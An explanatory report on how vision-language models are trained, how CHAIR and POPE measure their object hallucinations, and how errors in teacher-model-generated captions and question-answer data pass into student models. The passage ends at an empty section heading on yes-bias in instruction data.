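# Hallucinations in model-written training data for vision-language models, and the human-annotated alternatives

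## How vision-language models are trained and how their hallucinations are measured

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use them to describe photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and operate software from screenshots. Developers train these models on very large collections of images paired with text. Since 2023, much of that text has come from other AI models rather than from people looking at the images, and some of it describes things the images do not show.

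A hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. The term covers false statements both in the training text and in what a trained model writes for users.

### The usual design

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a language model writes the text, and a small connector converts the encoder's output into a form that the language model can process. Developers usually use an encoder and a language model that have already been trained. Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, point out that learning a mapping between two pretrained models often takes less computing than training both from scratch.

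LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), shows the design in its simplest form. Its encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions. The encoder divides the picture into small square patches and outputs a vector (a list of numbers) for each. LLaVA's connector is a single matrix. Multiplying a patch vector by this matrix gives a new vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes the new vectors alongside the user's question, as extra tokens (the words and word fragments that it reads and writes).

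Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, list Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Molmo among the later models that keep this arrangement but replace the single matrix with a small neural network. They also mention "native" models that have no separate image encoder, which they consider a more speculative direction.

All of these models learn by predicting text. Given an image v, an instruction q and a target answer made of the tokens x₁ to x_L, training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability

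p(answer | v, q) = p(x₁ | v, q) × p(x₂ | v, q, x₁) × … × p(x_L | v, q, x₁, …, x_L₋₁).

The training loss counts only the tokens of the answer, and it does not depend on whether the answer is true. If the target answer mentions a backpack, training makes the word "backpack" more probable given that image and the preceding words, even if the image doesn't contain a backpack.

### Caption pre-training and visual instruction tuning

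Training usually starts with caption pre-training, in which the model learns to caption images. Liu and colleagues used about 595,000 captioned web images and trained only the connector, keeping the encoder and the language model fixed. Each record contains an image, a request for a short description, and the caption as the target answer. For example, COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs whose captions and object labels come from human annotators, includes a picture of people loading a car. A pre-training record could pair this picture with the request "Provide a brief description of the given image" and the answer "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV."

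In the next stage, visual instruction tuning, the model learns to carry out varied instructions about images. Liu and colleagues updated the connector and the language model together, using 158,000 records: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that require reasoning. For the picture of the car, one question is "What type of vehicle is featured in the image?" and the answer is "The image features a black sport utility vehicle (SUV)." A longer record includes a question about the challenges the people face, answered with a paragraph about luggage space and the driver's view. GPT-4 wrote these answers from captions and object coordinates, without seeing the photograph. On eight GPUs, caption pre-training took under four hours and instruction tuning under ten.

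Later developers have mostly kept this recipe, with variations. *PerceptionLM* (Cho, Madotto and colleagues, 2025) first trained only the connector on 1 million generated captions, then the whole model on 72 million mostly generated samples, and finally the whole model on a mix of 19 million samples that included its new human-annotated data. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) dropped the connector-only step and trained every part on captions from the start. *GroundAnything* (2026) and *V-GIFT* (2026) still begin by aligning the connector on image-caption pairs.

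### Where the training text comes from

The text in these records can come from people, programs or other AI models. The training data for Molmo, the open model that Deitke and colleagues built, include text from all three.

For human-annotated data, the team asked annotators to describe each image aloud for 60 to 90 seconds. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model tidied the transcripts into captions that average 196 words, compared with 11 for COCO captions. The captions count as human-annotated despite the editing because their content comes from a person who looked at the image. For rule-based data, a program drew 826,000 watch and clock faces set to random times and paired each with a question about the time. The program had set the hands, so the correct answers were already on record. For generated data, the team gave a language model only the caption of each image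 and had it write a total of 214,000 question-answer pairs.

A teacher is a model that writes training text, a student is a model that learns from that text, and distillation is training a student on a teacher's outputs. A text-only teacher, like the one used for those 214,000 pairs, works from captions, object lists or coordinates, while an image-reading teacher receives the picture. Many papers call generated data "synthetic", but the term is used loosely, and Deitke and colleagues also apply it to their clock faces.

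Generated text became the default after 2023 largely because human-written data was slow and expensive to collect. Instruction tuning needs a wide variety of questions and answers, but Liu and colleagues found little such data for images, partly because collecting it from crowd workers takes time and the task is hard to define. Dense captions, which are descriptions of a paragraph or more, are also hard to collect. Deitke and colleagues report that annotators who have to type them concentrate on a few salient things, work slowly, and may paste in text from a commercial model.

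ChatGPT-family models have also matched or beaten crowd workers on several text annotation tasks, and *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives this as a reason for generating its own data with GPT-4 and GPT-4V. But because these results come from text tasks, they are weak evidence that a model will describe pictures accurately.

GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, gave developers a strong model for generating training data from images, and models trained on such data did well on benchmarks. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that proprietary models produced 99.8% of what the developers of LLaVA-OneVision, a successor to LLaVA, call their high-quality knowledge data. In 2025 Cho and colleagues described generated annotation as the "predominant paradigm" and a cheap substitute for human labels. They generated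 66.1 million samples themselves, using only open models, and collected 2.87 million new ones with human annotators. In 2026 Shapourian and colleagues found that many competitive open models still relied heavily on text distilled from closed ones.

### Object, attribute and relation hallucinations

A photograph might show a woman reading a book on a park bench. A brown dog lies on the grass under the bench, and a red bicycle leans against a tree.

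Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, sort false statements about such a picture by what they get wrong. "A handbag lies beside her" is an object hallucination because the picture contains no handbag. Calling the dog a cat is also an object hallucination. "The bicycle is blue" is an attribute hallucination because the bicycle is in the picture but the description gives it a false property. "The dog is sitting on the bench" is a relation hallucination because the dog and the bench are both in the picture but the description gets their arrangement wrong.

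The borders between these categories are partly a matter of convention. Bai and colleagues would classify "two dogs" under attributes, while *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) places the number of objects at the object level. Leaving something out, such as the bicycle, is a different kind of failure, which human judges mind less than a false statement and most hallucination research excludes.

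### Counting false objects with CHAIR

The oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it in two versions:

CHAIR per object = false objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one false object ÷ all captions

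A program finds the objects in a caption by matching its words against 80 object types from COCO and a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if it appears either in COCO's object labels or in the captions that people wrote for the image. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both, because human captions leave out many labeled objects and the labels miss some objects that people mention. For example, COCO labels dining tables, but people also write "table" for a coffee table.

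Three invented captions for the park photograph show the arithmetic.

| Caption | Objects mentioned | False objects |
|---|---|---|
| A woman reads a book on a bench. | 3 (person, book, bench) | 0 |
| A woman on a bench with a dog and a handbag. | 4 (person, bench, dog, handbag) | 1 (handbag) |
| A dog sits on a bench beside a blue bicycle. | 3 (dog, bench, bicycle) | 0 |

One of the ten objects mentioned in the captions is false, so CHAIR per object is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. One of the three captions contains a false object, so CHAIR per caption is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. The last caption gets a perfect score even though it gives the bicycle the wrong colour and puts the dog in the wrong place, because CHAIR measures only object hallucinations, and only for the 80 types of object on its list.

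CHAIR also does not measure how much a caption leaves out. A model can lower its score by mentioning fewer objects, so *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports both CHAIR and the share of labelled objects that the captions mention.

### Why longer captions score worse

The per-caption version has a further weakness that matters a great deal for dense captions. Suppose that each object a model mentions has a probability p of being false, independently of the others. A caption that mentions n objects then contains at least one false object with probability

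1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p = 5%, the expected CHAIR per caption is 14% with three objects per caption, 40% with ten, and 64% with twenty. CHAIR per object stays at 5% throughout. The model is equally accurate in each case, but longer captions give it more chances to name a false object. Real mistakes are not fully independent, but extending a caption can still only add such chances.

Measurements show the effect, usually mixed with some real loss of accuracy. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave several models two similar requests, for "a short caption" and for "a brief description". MiniGPT-4, an early model, wrote captions averaging 24.7 in length for the first request and 116.2 for the second. Its CHAIR per object rose from 6.7% to 9.2%, while its CHAIR per caption more than tripled, from 9.5% to 31.5%.

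The same pattern appears in training data. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, scored three sets of captions that language models had written or enriched for COCO images. CHAIR per object was 2.2% for CapsFusion, whose captions have about 17 tokens, and 5.7% for ShareGPT4V, whose captions have about 166. CHAIR per caption was 3.5% for CapsFusion and 20.7% for ShareGPT4V. The longer captions were less accurate for each object they mentioned, but the per-caption figures make the relative gap look more than twice as large.

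COCO's human captions scored zero on both measures in that comparison because CHAIR treats anything they mention as present. The scores are therefore not evidence that the people who wrote the captions made no mistakes.

Recent evaluations often use long captions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for instance, uses a prompt for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens. Per-caption scores from such a test can't be compared with scores for one-sentence captions.

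### Yes-or-no questions with POPE

Li and colleagues also found that CHAIR scores change with the wording of the request, and they proposed a benchmark that avoids free text. Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation (POPE) consists of questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?" The original version has six questions for each of 500 COCO images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. COCO's human labels, which contain some errors, determine which objects count as present.

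POPE has three settings, which differ in difficulty because they choose the absent objects differently. The random setting uses any absent object, the popular setting uses the absent objects most frequent in the whole dataset, and the adversarial setting uses those that most often appear together with the objects in the picture. For the park photograph, a handbag might be an adversarial choice, since handbags often appear in pictures with people. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the enlarged version, which draws on three datasets and has 27,000 questions.

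The even split between present and absent objects helps reveal a model that answers yes to every question. Such a model gets 1,500 of the 3,000 questions in one setting right, an accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing. Its precision, the share of its yes answers that are correct, is also 50%. Its recall, the share of present objects for which it answers yes, is 100%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to 66.7%. A model with an F1 score in the high sixties may therefore hardly use the picture at all, even though the score can look merely mediocre.

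Several early models answered yes to almost every question. In the adversarial setting, LLaVA said yes to 99.1% of the questions and was correct on 50.8%. The accuracy of InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, fell from 88.7% in the random setting to 74.4% in the adversarial one. Bai and colleagues link the tendency to say yes to instruction data that rarely ask about anything absent from the image.

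Li and colleagues present POPE as more stable than CHAIR when the prompt is reworded. LLaVA's F1 score on POPE had a standard deviation of 0.78 points across four wordings of the question, while its per-object CHAIR score had one of 3.22 across four wordings of the caption request. But LLaVA's average F1 score in that test was 67.4%, about what a model would get by always answering yes, and a model that always gives the same answer would have a stable score however the question was worded.

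The comparison between the models' yes-or-no answers and their captions is more convincing. InstructBLIP answered "no" when asked about the presence of 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects and mentioned only 5 of them. But the comparison covers two models from 2023, and a yes-or-no answer is still an indirect measure of what a model writes in a long description.

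CHAIR and the original POPE also both rely on COCO, whose images are in the training data of most vision-language models. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* argues that scores on these images therefore understate how much models hallucinate on other images. One model in that study answered 81.4% of adversarial questions correctly on COCO images. On images from another dataset, Objects365, its accuracy was 70.8% for the same 80 object types and 64.1% for types outside COCO's list. Objects365 images also have more labelled objects, which may explain part of the drop.

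## How generated captions and question-answer pairs acquire false statements

False statements enter training text for vision-language models at different points, depending on how developers generate it. A text-only teacher model works from a written summary of the image and has to supply the details the summary omits, while a teacher model that reads the image can misperceive it. Many pipelines add a second model that edits, merges or builds on existing text, usually without the image to check it against.

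### Writing from captions and box coordinates

GPT-4 wrote the 158,000 instruction records for LLaVA from text alone. Liu and colleagues described each COCO photograph to it with the photograph's five human-written captions and a list of labelled boxes. Each box consists of an object name and four numbers, which give the object's left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the image's width and height. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could interpret such coordinates well and ChatGPT could not, which was one reason for choosing GPT-4.

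In the prompt for conversations, Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was seeing the image and asked it to answer in that tone. They asked for questions about counts, locations and relative positions, but only ones with definite answers. Such questions are hard to write from short captions, which rarely include those details.

The prompt also included a few hand-made examples to imitate, and some of these already go beyond their captions. In one example, the captions mention a skier who looks at mountains, and the answer describes the skier as "enjoying the beautiful mountain scenery". A later answer in the same example is more careful and does not state for certain whether the skiing is cross-country or downhill.

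The table compares GPT-4's detailed description of the photograph of people loading a car, described earlier, with the captions and boxes GPT-4 was given. The twelve boxes mark three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and four cars. The largest car is the SUV, which extends from 26% to 79% of the image's width.

| Statement in the description | What the input contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
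| A black SUV stands in an underground parking area | Both details are in the captions | Supported |
| Three people are all packing luggage together | Three person boxes, and captions about people packing. One person's box is less than a quarter as tall as the tallest and lies inside the SUV's box | The third person's part in the packing is a guess |
| There are two backpacks and two suitcases | Four boxes, but one backpack box and one suitcase box overlap by 95% | Probably one bag counted twice |
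| One backpack is near the left rear wheel | A backpack box below the SUV's box. The input mentions no wheels and does not give the direction the car faces | Invented detail |
| One suitcase is near the centre of the parking area | A suitcase box between 10% and 17% of the image's width | Invented detail; the box is close to the left edge |
| A bicycle is on the left side of the vehicle | A bicycle box near the left end of the SUV's box | Supported |
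| One car is behind the SUV and slightly to the left | The other three car boxes all begin at 78% of the width or further right | Contradicted by the boxes |

This check uses the input, not the photograph, so an invented detail could still happen to be true. The doubled bag probably began as a mistake in COCO's human labels, which GPT-4 then turned into a definite count. In the reasoning record for the same image, GPT-4 uses "multiple suitcases and backpacks" as evidence that the group has a lot to carry.

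Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *To See is to Believe*, show other LLaVA records with wrong answers about colour and location, and attribute the errors to generating the answers without the image. They present selected cases and do not measure how common such errors are. To fix the problem, they gave GPT-4V both the image and the box labels, which produced 220,000 records for 110,000 images. These records contain more words for colour, position, size and similar properties than LLaVA's do, which shows that they are more detailed but not that they are more accurate.

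*SVIT* (2023) kept the text-only method but gave GPT-4 more detailed input. GPT-4 generated the dataset's 4.2 million records from captions, bounding boxes and descriptions of individual image regions, drawn from COCO and another annotated collection, Visual Genome. The added detail left fewer gaps, but GPT-4 still had to omit or guess whatever the annotators had not written down.

### Polishing a weak captioner's output

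MiniGPT-4 (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) learned from a much smaller set of descriptions, which an early version of the model wrote. The researchers had trained only the layer that connects this version's image encoder to its language model, using about 5 million image-text pairs. They gave it 5,000 images and asked for as many details as possible. When a description had 80 tokens or fewer, they prompted the model to continue.

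The resulting text was often poor. In a separate test on 100 COCO images, the same early version failed on 35% of detailed descriptions because of problems such as repeated words, broken sentences and irrelevant content. Zhu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT remove repetition and meaningless characters and rewrite incomplete sentences.

ChatGPT received only the text, so it could recognise a broken sentence but could not check whether a tablecloth mentioned in a fluent sentence was in the picture. Completing a broken sentence could also require guessing what the picture showed, so the repair step could add new errors.

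People then checked the descriptions, and about 3,500 of the 5,000 remained. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a check of correctness, but the steps they spell out concern wording. They filtered out stock apologies such as "I'm sorry I made a mistake" and deleted redundant sentences, so it is unclear how many false objects the check caught.

### Describing the image directly

A teacher model that sees the image does not have to depend on annotations of it. *ShareGPT4V* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a COCO photograph of a railway platform. One human caption describes the train as arriving, another as leaving and a third as passing by. The LLaVA description, which was written from annotations, has people waiting for a train to arrive, then places the train at the platform in the next sentence. It also suggests that someone set down a backpack while waiting.

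GPT-4V, which received the photograph, transcribed the platform number and two notices and wrote that the train was moving away. Chen and colleagues consider this description more accurate. A viewer can check the text on the signs, but a single photograph is limited evidence of which way a train is moving.

GPT-4V wrote 100,000 captions for photographs, artworks, landmarks and pictures of celebrities. It was instructed to include colours, counts, exact positions and any visible text. For landmarks and celebrities, the prompt also included a name. GPT-4V was told to describe only what it could determine confidently and to keep aesthetic remarks to a minimum, but it followed these instructions only in part. For example, its caption for a boy at bat calls the anticipation "palpable" and describes the promise of action.

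Chen and colleagues then trained their own model, Share-Captioner, on the 100,000 GPT-4V captions and used it to caption 1.2 million images. Most of the dataset's captions therefore come from Share-Captioner, which can reproduce GPT-4V's mistakes and add new ones. One of the sample captions describes a tower with a clock face "on each of its four sides". An ordinary photograph shows at most two sides of a square tower, so Share-Captioner must have inferred the others from typical clock towers.

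Chen and colleagues asked ten volunteers to compare the quality of GPT-4V's and Share-Captioner's captions for 100 images. The volunteers preferred GPT-4V's caption in 38.2% of cases and Share-Captioner's in 35.3%, and found the two comparable in the rest. This suggests that they liked the captions about equally, but it doesn't show how many statements in either model's captions were false.

Image-reading models make many kinds of error. In *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Rawte, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had four annotators sort the errors in 2,000 samples that models had written about news photographs. One model read the word "GIRL" on an ultrasound scan as "julian". Others placed a coast in Newfoundland in Brittany and mistook a skateboarder for a surfer. The categories also include miscounting, naming the wrong person and mentioning unrelated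 objects. If its captions were correct, a text-only teacher would make few of the reading and recognition errors, so giving the teacher the image changes the kinds of error as well as their number.

Errors may also pass from one captioning model to another trained on its output. In *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, Lai, Saveris and colleagues (2024) asked the LLaVA and ShareGPT4V models for a three-sentence description of an image. Both wrote more than three sentences and included invented content. Lai and colleagues suspect this is partly because such models are trained on instruction data that is itself often model-generated, but the example does not test this.

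### Merging several sources

Some developers have a language model add information to existing captions. In *FuseCap*, Rotstein, Bensaïd and colleagues (2023) ran specialised vision models on each image to detect objects, predict attributes such as colour and size, and read visible text. They used ChatGPT to merge the outputs with the original caption for 20,000 examples. They then trained a smaller language model, Flan-T5, on these examples and used it to produce 12 million enriched captions.

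The original caption for one photograph mentions only two men with glasses looking at something. The enriched caption adds their hair and beard colours, an open blue laptop on a table in front of them, and a gray cat nearby. If the detector had labelled a cushion as a cat, the language model could not have detected the error.

Relations between objects are a second weak point. The vision models supplied objects and attributes, which the prompt listed from left to right. This order roughly indicates the layout, but it does not establish that the laptop is on the table or that the table is in front of the men. The language model had to infer such relations from the list, the original caption and its training.

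*CapsFusion* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) merged two captions for each image: the text that accompanied it on the web and a short description by the captioning model BLIP. The web text often contains names and places but is badly written, while BLIP's captions are tidy and generic. ChatGPT merged a million pairs, and a version of the open model LLaMA-2 trained on the results then did the merging at larger scale. Yu and colleagues warned in the prompt that BLIP's captions "may contain false information". The warning was accurate, but a language model that cannot see the image can act on it only when the web text contradicts BLIP's caption. The paper shows cases in which the merged caption corrected a BLIP error.

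Merging captions can also falsely connect two true statements. One web caption is for an "Honest Game Trailer" about the video game Minecraft, and BLIP's caption describes a man holding a creeper, a monster from the game. The merged caption describes a trailer "featuring" that image, but neither source establishes that the image appears in the trailer.

Rewriting the web text alone is riskier because the rewriting model has no description of the image. The web caption "Wedding Day Blackboard" belongs to a picture of a sign asking guests for advice and good wishes. LaCLIP, an earlier method that works this way, rewrote it to describe a romantic photograph of two people on their wedding day, which Yu and colleagues mark as a hallucination. Their own system got the sign and its message from the BLIP caption, despite that caption's faults.

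Web text can also add facts that are true but not visible in the image. For example, the caption for a picture of a horse trailer includes its model year and the length of its living quarters. These details may well be correct, but a student model could not learn to read them from the photograph, and they count as hallucinations if the image does not support them.

### Questions written from generated captions

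Developers often create question-answer pairs from captions, as they did for Molmo, whose captions came from people. When a model writes the caption instead, the caption's false statements pass into the questions and answers.

The description of the SUV could, for instance, yield the question "What is near the left rear wheel?" with the answer "A backpack". Another question might ask about the colour of the backpack by the wheel, which presupposes the invented location. A single false statement in the caption can become several training records. The conversion can also drop qualifying words, so that "likely in a public garage" becomes "a public garage".

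Suppose that 5% of the statements in a set of captions are false and that the question writer chooses among them without regard to their truth. If the question writer also independently makes a new mistake in 2% of its answers, the share of answers with an error from either source is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. Better question writing can reduce only the new mistakes, so removing the errors inherited from the captions requires checking the captions against the images.

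### An audit of the LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 data

In *HalluciDoctor*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated how much of the text from the first two routes is false. They split each record into sentences, extracted the objects, relations and attributes, and compared these with the image's labels. Their measure extends CHAIR but counts sentences, so a sentence with two false objects counts once in the object column.

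| Training data | Records | Sentences with a false object | Sentences with a false relation | Sentences with a false attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 158,000 | 28.1% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | about 3,500 | 22.6% | 35.6% | 31.6% |

One LLaVA description includes a false object, "a few traffic lights". It also says people have gathered to fly kites when they are sitting and watching, which is a false relation. The count included relations and attributes only when the objects concerned were present, so an invented dog did not also add errors about its colour and position.

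*HalluciDoctor* also gives a single figure of 32.6% for LLaVA, which matches the average of the three columns. It is not the share of sentences with at least one error, which must be at least 36.0% and would be higher if the three kinds of error often fell in different sentences.

All of these rates are estimates because the audit relied on labels from other models, as the existing human labels were too incomplete, particularly for relations and attributes. Yu and colleagues labeled objects with GroundingDINO, a model that finds named objects in images, and judged relations and attributes by BLIP's image-text similarity scores. If GroundingDINO missed a small backpack, a correct mention of it counted as false, and if it detected an object that wasn't there, a hallucinated mention of that object could pass. Similarity scores test relations, such as whether a dog is on a bench or under it,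 even less directly.

The two datasets have almost the same rate of false relations, although only one teacher saw the images. MiniGPT-4's weak captioner may have been as unreliable about relations as GPT-4 was without the images, but errors in the BLIP labels could also explain the similarity by raising both rates. The difference in false objects is easier to interpret because MiniGPT-4's captioner had access to the images, though the two datasets use different images and MiniGPT-4's texts are shorter on average.

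The audit does not cover ShareGPT4V, FuseCap or CapsFusion. Its figures also can't be compared with the CHAIR scores reported earlier for ShareGPT4V and CapsFusion, because those scores are not counts of sentences.

### Missing input, familiar combinations and long descriptions

Many of the errors in the LLaVA data come from missing input. The bounding boxes name and locate objects but don't give colours, actions or directions, and the captions give these only occasionally. This fits the audit, in which false relations and attributes were more common than false objects. But the MiniGPT-4 data show the same pattern, so missing input cannot be the whole explanation.

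A second cause is that some objects often occur together. Yu and colleagues found that hallucinations in the data frequently involve such combinations, such as cars and roads. A language model trained on many descriptions of roads will assign a high probability to a car whenever a road comes up. A text-only teacher's input contains nothing to correct this bias when the road is empty. An image-reading teacher can use the picture, but its language model has the same bias. The finding is a correlation in existing data, so it does not establish how many of the errors these combinations caused.

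*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from InstructBLIP, a vision-language model. Its caption for a photograph of a skier includes a snowboarder, a group of spectators, snow-covered trees and a chairlift, all of which are common at ski resorts but absent from the picture.

The example also shows the effect of length. InstructBLIP described the skier in its first sentence and added the invented objects in the sentences that followed. Nguyen and colleagues observe that object hallucination is a particular problem in longer, more detailed descriptions.

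Developers have often asked for long, detailed descriptions. One prompt that Liu and colleagues used was "Write an exhaustive depiction of the given image". Zhu and colleagues asked their model to describe everything it could see, then prompted it to continue if the answer was short. ShareGPT4V's GPT-4V captions average 942 characters, compared with 609 for LLaVA's detailed descriptions and 52 for COCO's captions. Once a teacher model has named the main objects, it can say more only by describing small or unclear details or by adding things that would plausibly be there.

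Zhu and colleagues measured how caption length affected hallucination in the finished MiniGPT-4. When they asked for fewer than 20 words, its captions averaged 28.8 words, and 7.2% of the objects mentioned were not in the image. When they asked for as much detail as possible, the captions averaged 175 words and the rate rose to 9.6%. An older model, BLIP-2, averaged 6.5 words, with a rate of 1.3%. Its lower rate may reflect differences between the models as well as shorter captions, but the two MiniGPT-4 results come from the same model.

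Longer captions also give a teacher more chances to make a false statement, as the earlier CHAIR arithmetic showed. Lai and colleagues had a language model break captions into separate assertions and found an average of 2.5 in their short captions, 8.1 in medium ones and 12.2 in dense ones. Shortening the captions would avoid some errors but remove the detail that makes dense captions useful for training.

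### How far the 2023 figures still apply

The audit figures still apply to the LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 records, and they matter wherever developers reuse those records unchanged. They are a poor guide to the accuracy of captions from current teacher models that take images as input, because GPT-4 wrote the LLaVA data without access to the images, and the captioner used for the MiniGPT-4 data was an unfinished model from early 2023.

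Recent papers may still test older teachers. Rawte and colleagues (2025) compare three captioners from 2023: Kosmos-2, MiniGPT-v2 and Sphinx. The captioners' scores range from 39 to 54 on a weighted index of 0 to 100, and are not percentages of false captions. Nguyen and colleagues (August 2026) used InstructBLIP, also from 2023, as their main baseline. Neither study reports an error rate for the image-reading teachers of 2025 and 2026.

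Those teachers probably make fewer mistakes per statement, since image-reading models have improved greatly. The size of the reduction is uncertain, and longer captions could offset part of it. The problem of missing input has changed less. A stronger language model may be more likely to leave a detail out, but if it writes questions from a caption alone, it still cannot check whether the backpack in that caption was in the picture.

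## How false training text changes the model trained on it

A student model learns the patterns in its training text, whether or not the text is true. How often it repeats a false statement depends on how often the teacher model made that statement, what kinds of pictures the teacher made it about, and how the student's output words are selected. Experiments broadly support this, but many change the length or style of the text along with its accuracy, so the effect of the false statements is hard to isolate.

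### Why the training loss favours copying errors

The training loss for an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to it:

loss = −log p(x₁ | v, q) − log p(x₂ | v, q, x₁) − … − log p(x_L | v, q, x₁, …, x_L₋₁)

*Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for training a student on a teacher's solutions. Each term is small if the student gave the next token a high probability and large if that probability was low.

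Many records put the student in nearly the same position, for example with a picture of a kitchen and a caption that so far reads "A kitchen with a stove and a". Suppose that the training text continues with token w in a fraction f(w) of these cases, and that the student gives w the probability p(w). The average loss at this point is

−Σ f(w) log p(w) = −Σ f(w) log f(w) + Σ f(w) log [f(w) ÷ p(w)].

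The first sum on the right depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when p(w) = f(w) for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. If some of the text is false, a student that is more truthful than the text has a higher loss than one that matches it.

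### An example with kitchen clocks

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of kitchens, 200 of which show a clock. The teacher's captions mention a clock for all 200, but also for 100 of the 800 kitchens that don't have one. The student detects clocks perfectly, so it can treat kitchens with clocks differently from kitchens without them.

Every caption of a kitchen with a clock mentions it, and the loss is lowest if the student always does the same. Of the 800 captions of kitchens without a clock, 100 mention one, so the loss is lowest if the student mentions a clock in these kitchens with a probability of 12.5%. The average loss on this choice is then 0.377, using natural logarithms. A student with a probability of only 1% would make this error less often, but its loss would be 0.584, and further training would push the probability back up.

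If the student samples, meaning it picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has learned, it will mention a clock in one in eight new kitchens that have none. In 1,000 similar kitchens, it would mention about 300 clocks, about 100 of them false, just as in the training captions. This happens even if the student sees perfectly, because it has learned that captions sometimes mention clocks that are not there.

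A model can also choose the most probable word every time, which removes scattered errors but makes systematic ones more frequent. If the 100 false clocks are scattered at random, the student will never mention a clock in a clockless kitchen, because the probability of one is 12.5%, less than half. If all 100 are instead in captions of the 150 clockless kitchens that have a bare wall above the stove, the probability that a caption of such a kitchen mentions a clock is 67%, and the student will add one to all 150.

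The example is simplified: it treats the mention of a clock as a single decision and assumes that training continues until the loss is as low as possible. In practice, developers usually start from a pretrained student that may already describe clocks accurately, and a short round of fine-tuning may move it only part of the way towards the new text. Real students also fail to detect some objects, and even accurate captions of those objects can teach them to guess, as the next section explains.

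### Captioning models trained on human and generated captions

Hirota and colleagues, who scored several sets of generated captions with CHAIR, also trained models on them. They fine-tuned four copies of the captioning model BLIP for five passes over COCO's training images, one with COCO's human captions and the others with three generated sets. Each model then captioned COCO's validation images. The table gives the scores of the training captions, followed by those of the trained model.

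| Training captions | Length in tokens | Share of objects mentioned | CHAIR per object | CHAIR per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (human) | 11.3 → 10.9 | 42.6% → 45.7% | 0% → 3.1% | 0% → 4.7% |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 → 15.3 | 44.6% → 48.0% | 2.2% → 4.4% | 3.5% → 7.2% |
| FuseCap | 39.8 → 42.0 | 59.4% → 56.9% | 4.0% → 6.3% | 9.2% → 13.2% |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 → 153.8 | 61.7% → 56.3% | 5.7% → 6.9% | 20.7% → 21.5% |

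The models rank in the same order as their training captions on both CHAIR measures, as expected from the loss argument. The model trained on ShareGPT4V names an object that isn't in the image in 21.5% of its captions, compared with 4.7% for the model trained on human captions.

Some of that gap comes from length, since the ShareGPT4V model's captions are 14 times as long as the COCO model's. By the earlier formula for CHAIR per caption, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the scores correspond to roughly 3.4 object mentions per caption for the ShareGPT4V model and 1.5 for the COCO model. If the COCO model mentioned 3.4 objects per caption at the same error rate per object, about 10% of its captions would contain a false object. Extra mentions would then explain about a third of the gap, and the ShareGPT4V model's higher error rate per object would explain the rest.

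The error rate per object also tends to rise with caption length. The CapsFusion model is a fairer comparison because its captions are only about four tokens longer than the COCO model's. Its error rate per object is 4.4%, against 3.1% for the COCO model. This suggests that the training text has an effect beyond length, but the difference is small and comes from two training runs.

The paper's headline result is that models trained on the generated captions "increase hallucination by 59.5%". This figure matches the average rise in CHAIR per object from each dataset to the model trained on it: 21% for ShareGPT4V, 57.5% for FuseCap and 100% for CapsFusion. It is apparently not a comparison with models trained on human captions, though the wording suggests one. CapsFusion has the largest percentage rise mainly because its captions had the lowest starting error rate.

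Hirota and colleagues interpret the rise as amplification, meaning that the models exaggerate the errors in their training text. But the rise is largest for COCO's human captions, at 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for ShareGPT4V, 2.3 for FuseCap and 2.2 for CapsFusion. A simpler explanation is that BLIP makes mistakes of its own whatever text it learns from. Some of the 3.1 points could be inherited human mistakes, because the zero for COCO's captions is partly an artefact of how CHAIR works, as noted earlier. Even so, the results support inheritance better than amplification.

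### Instruction data and the bias towards yes

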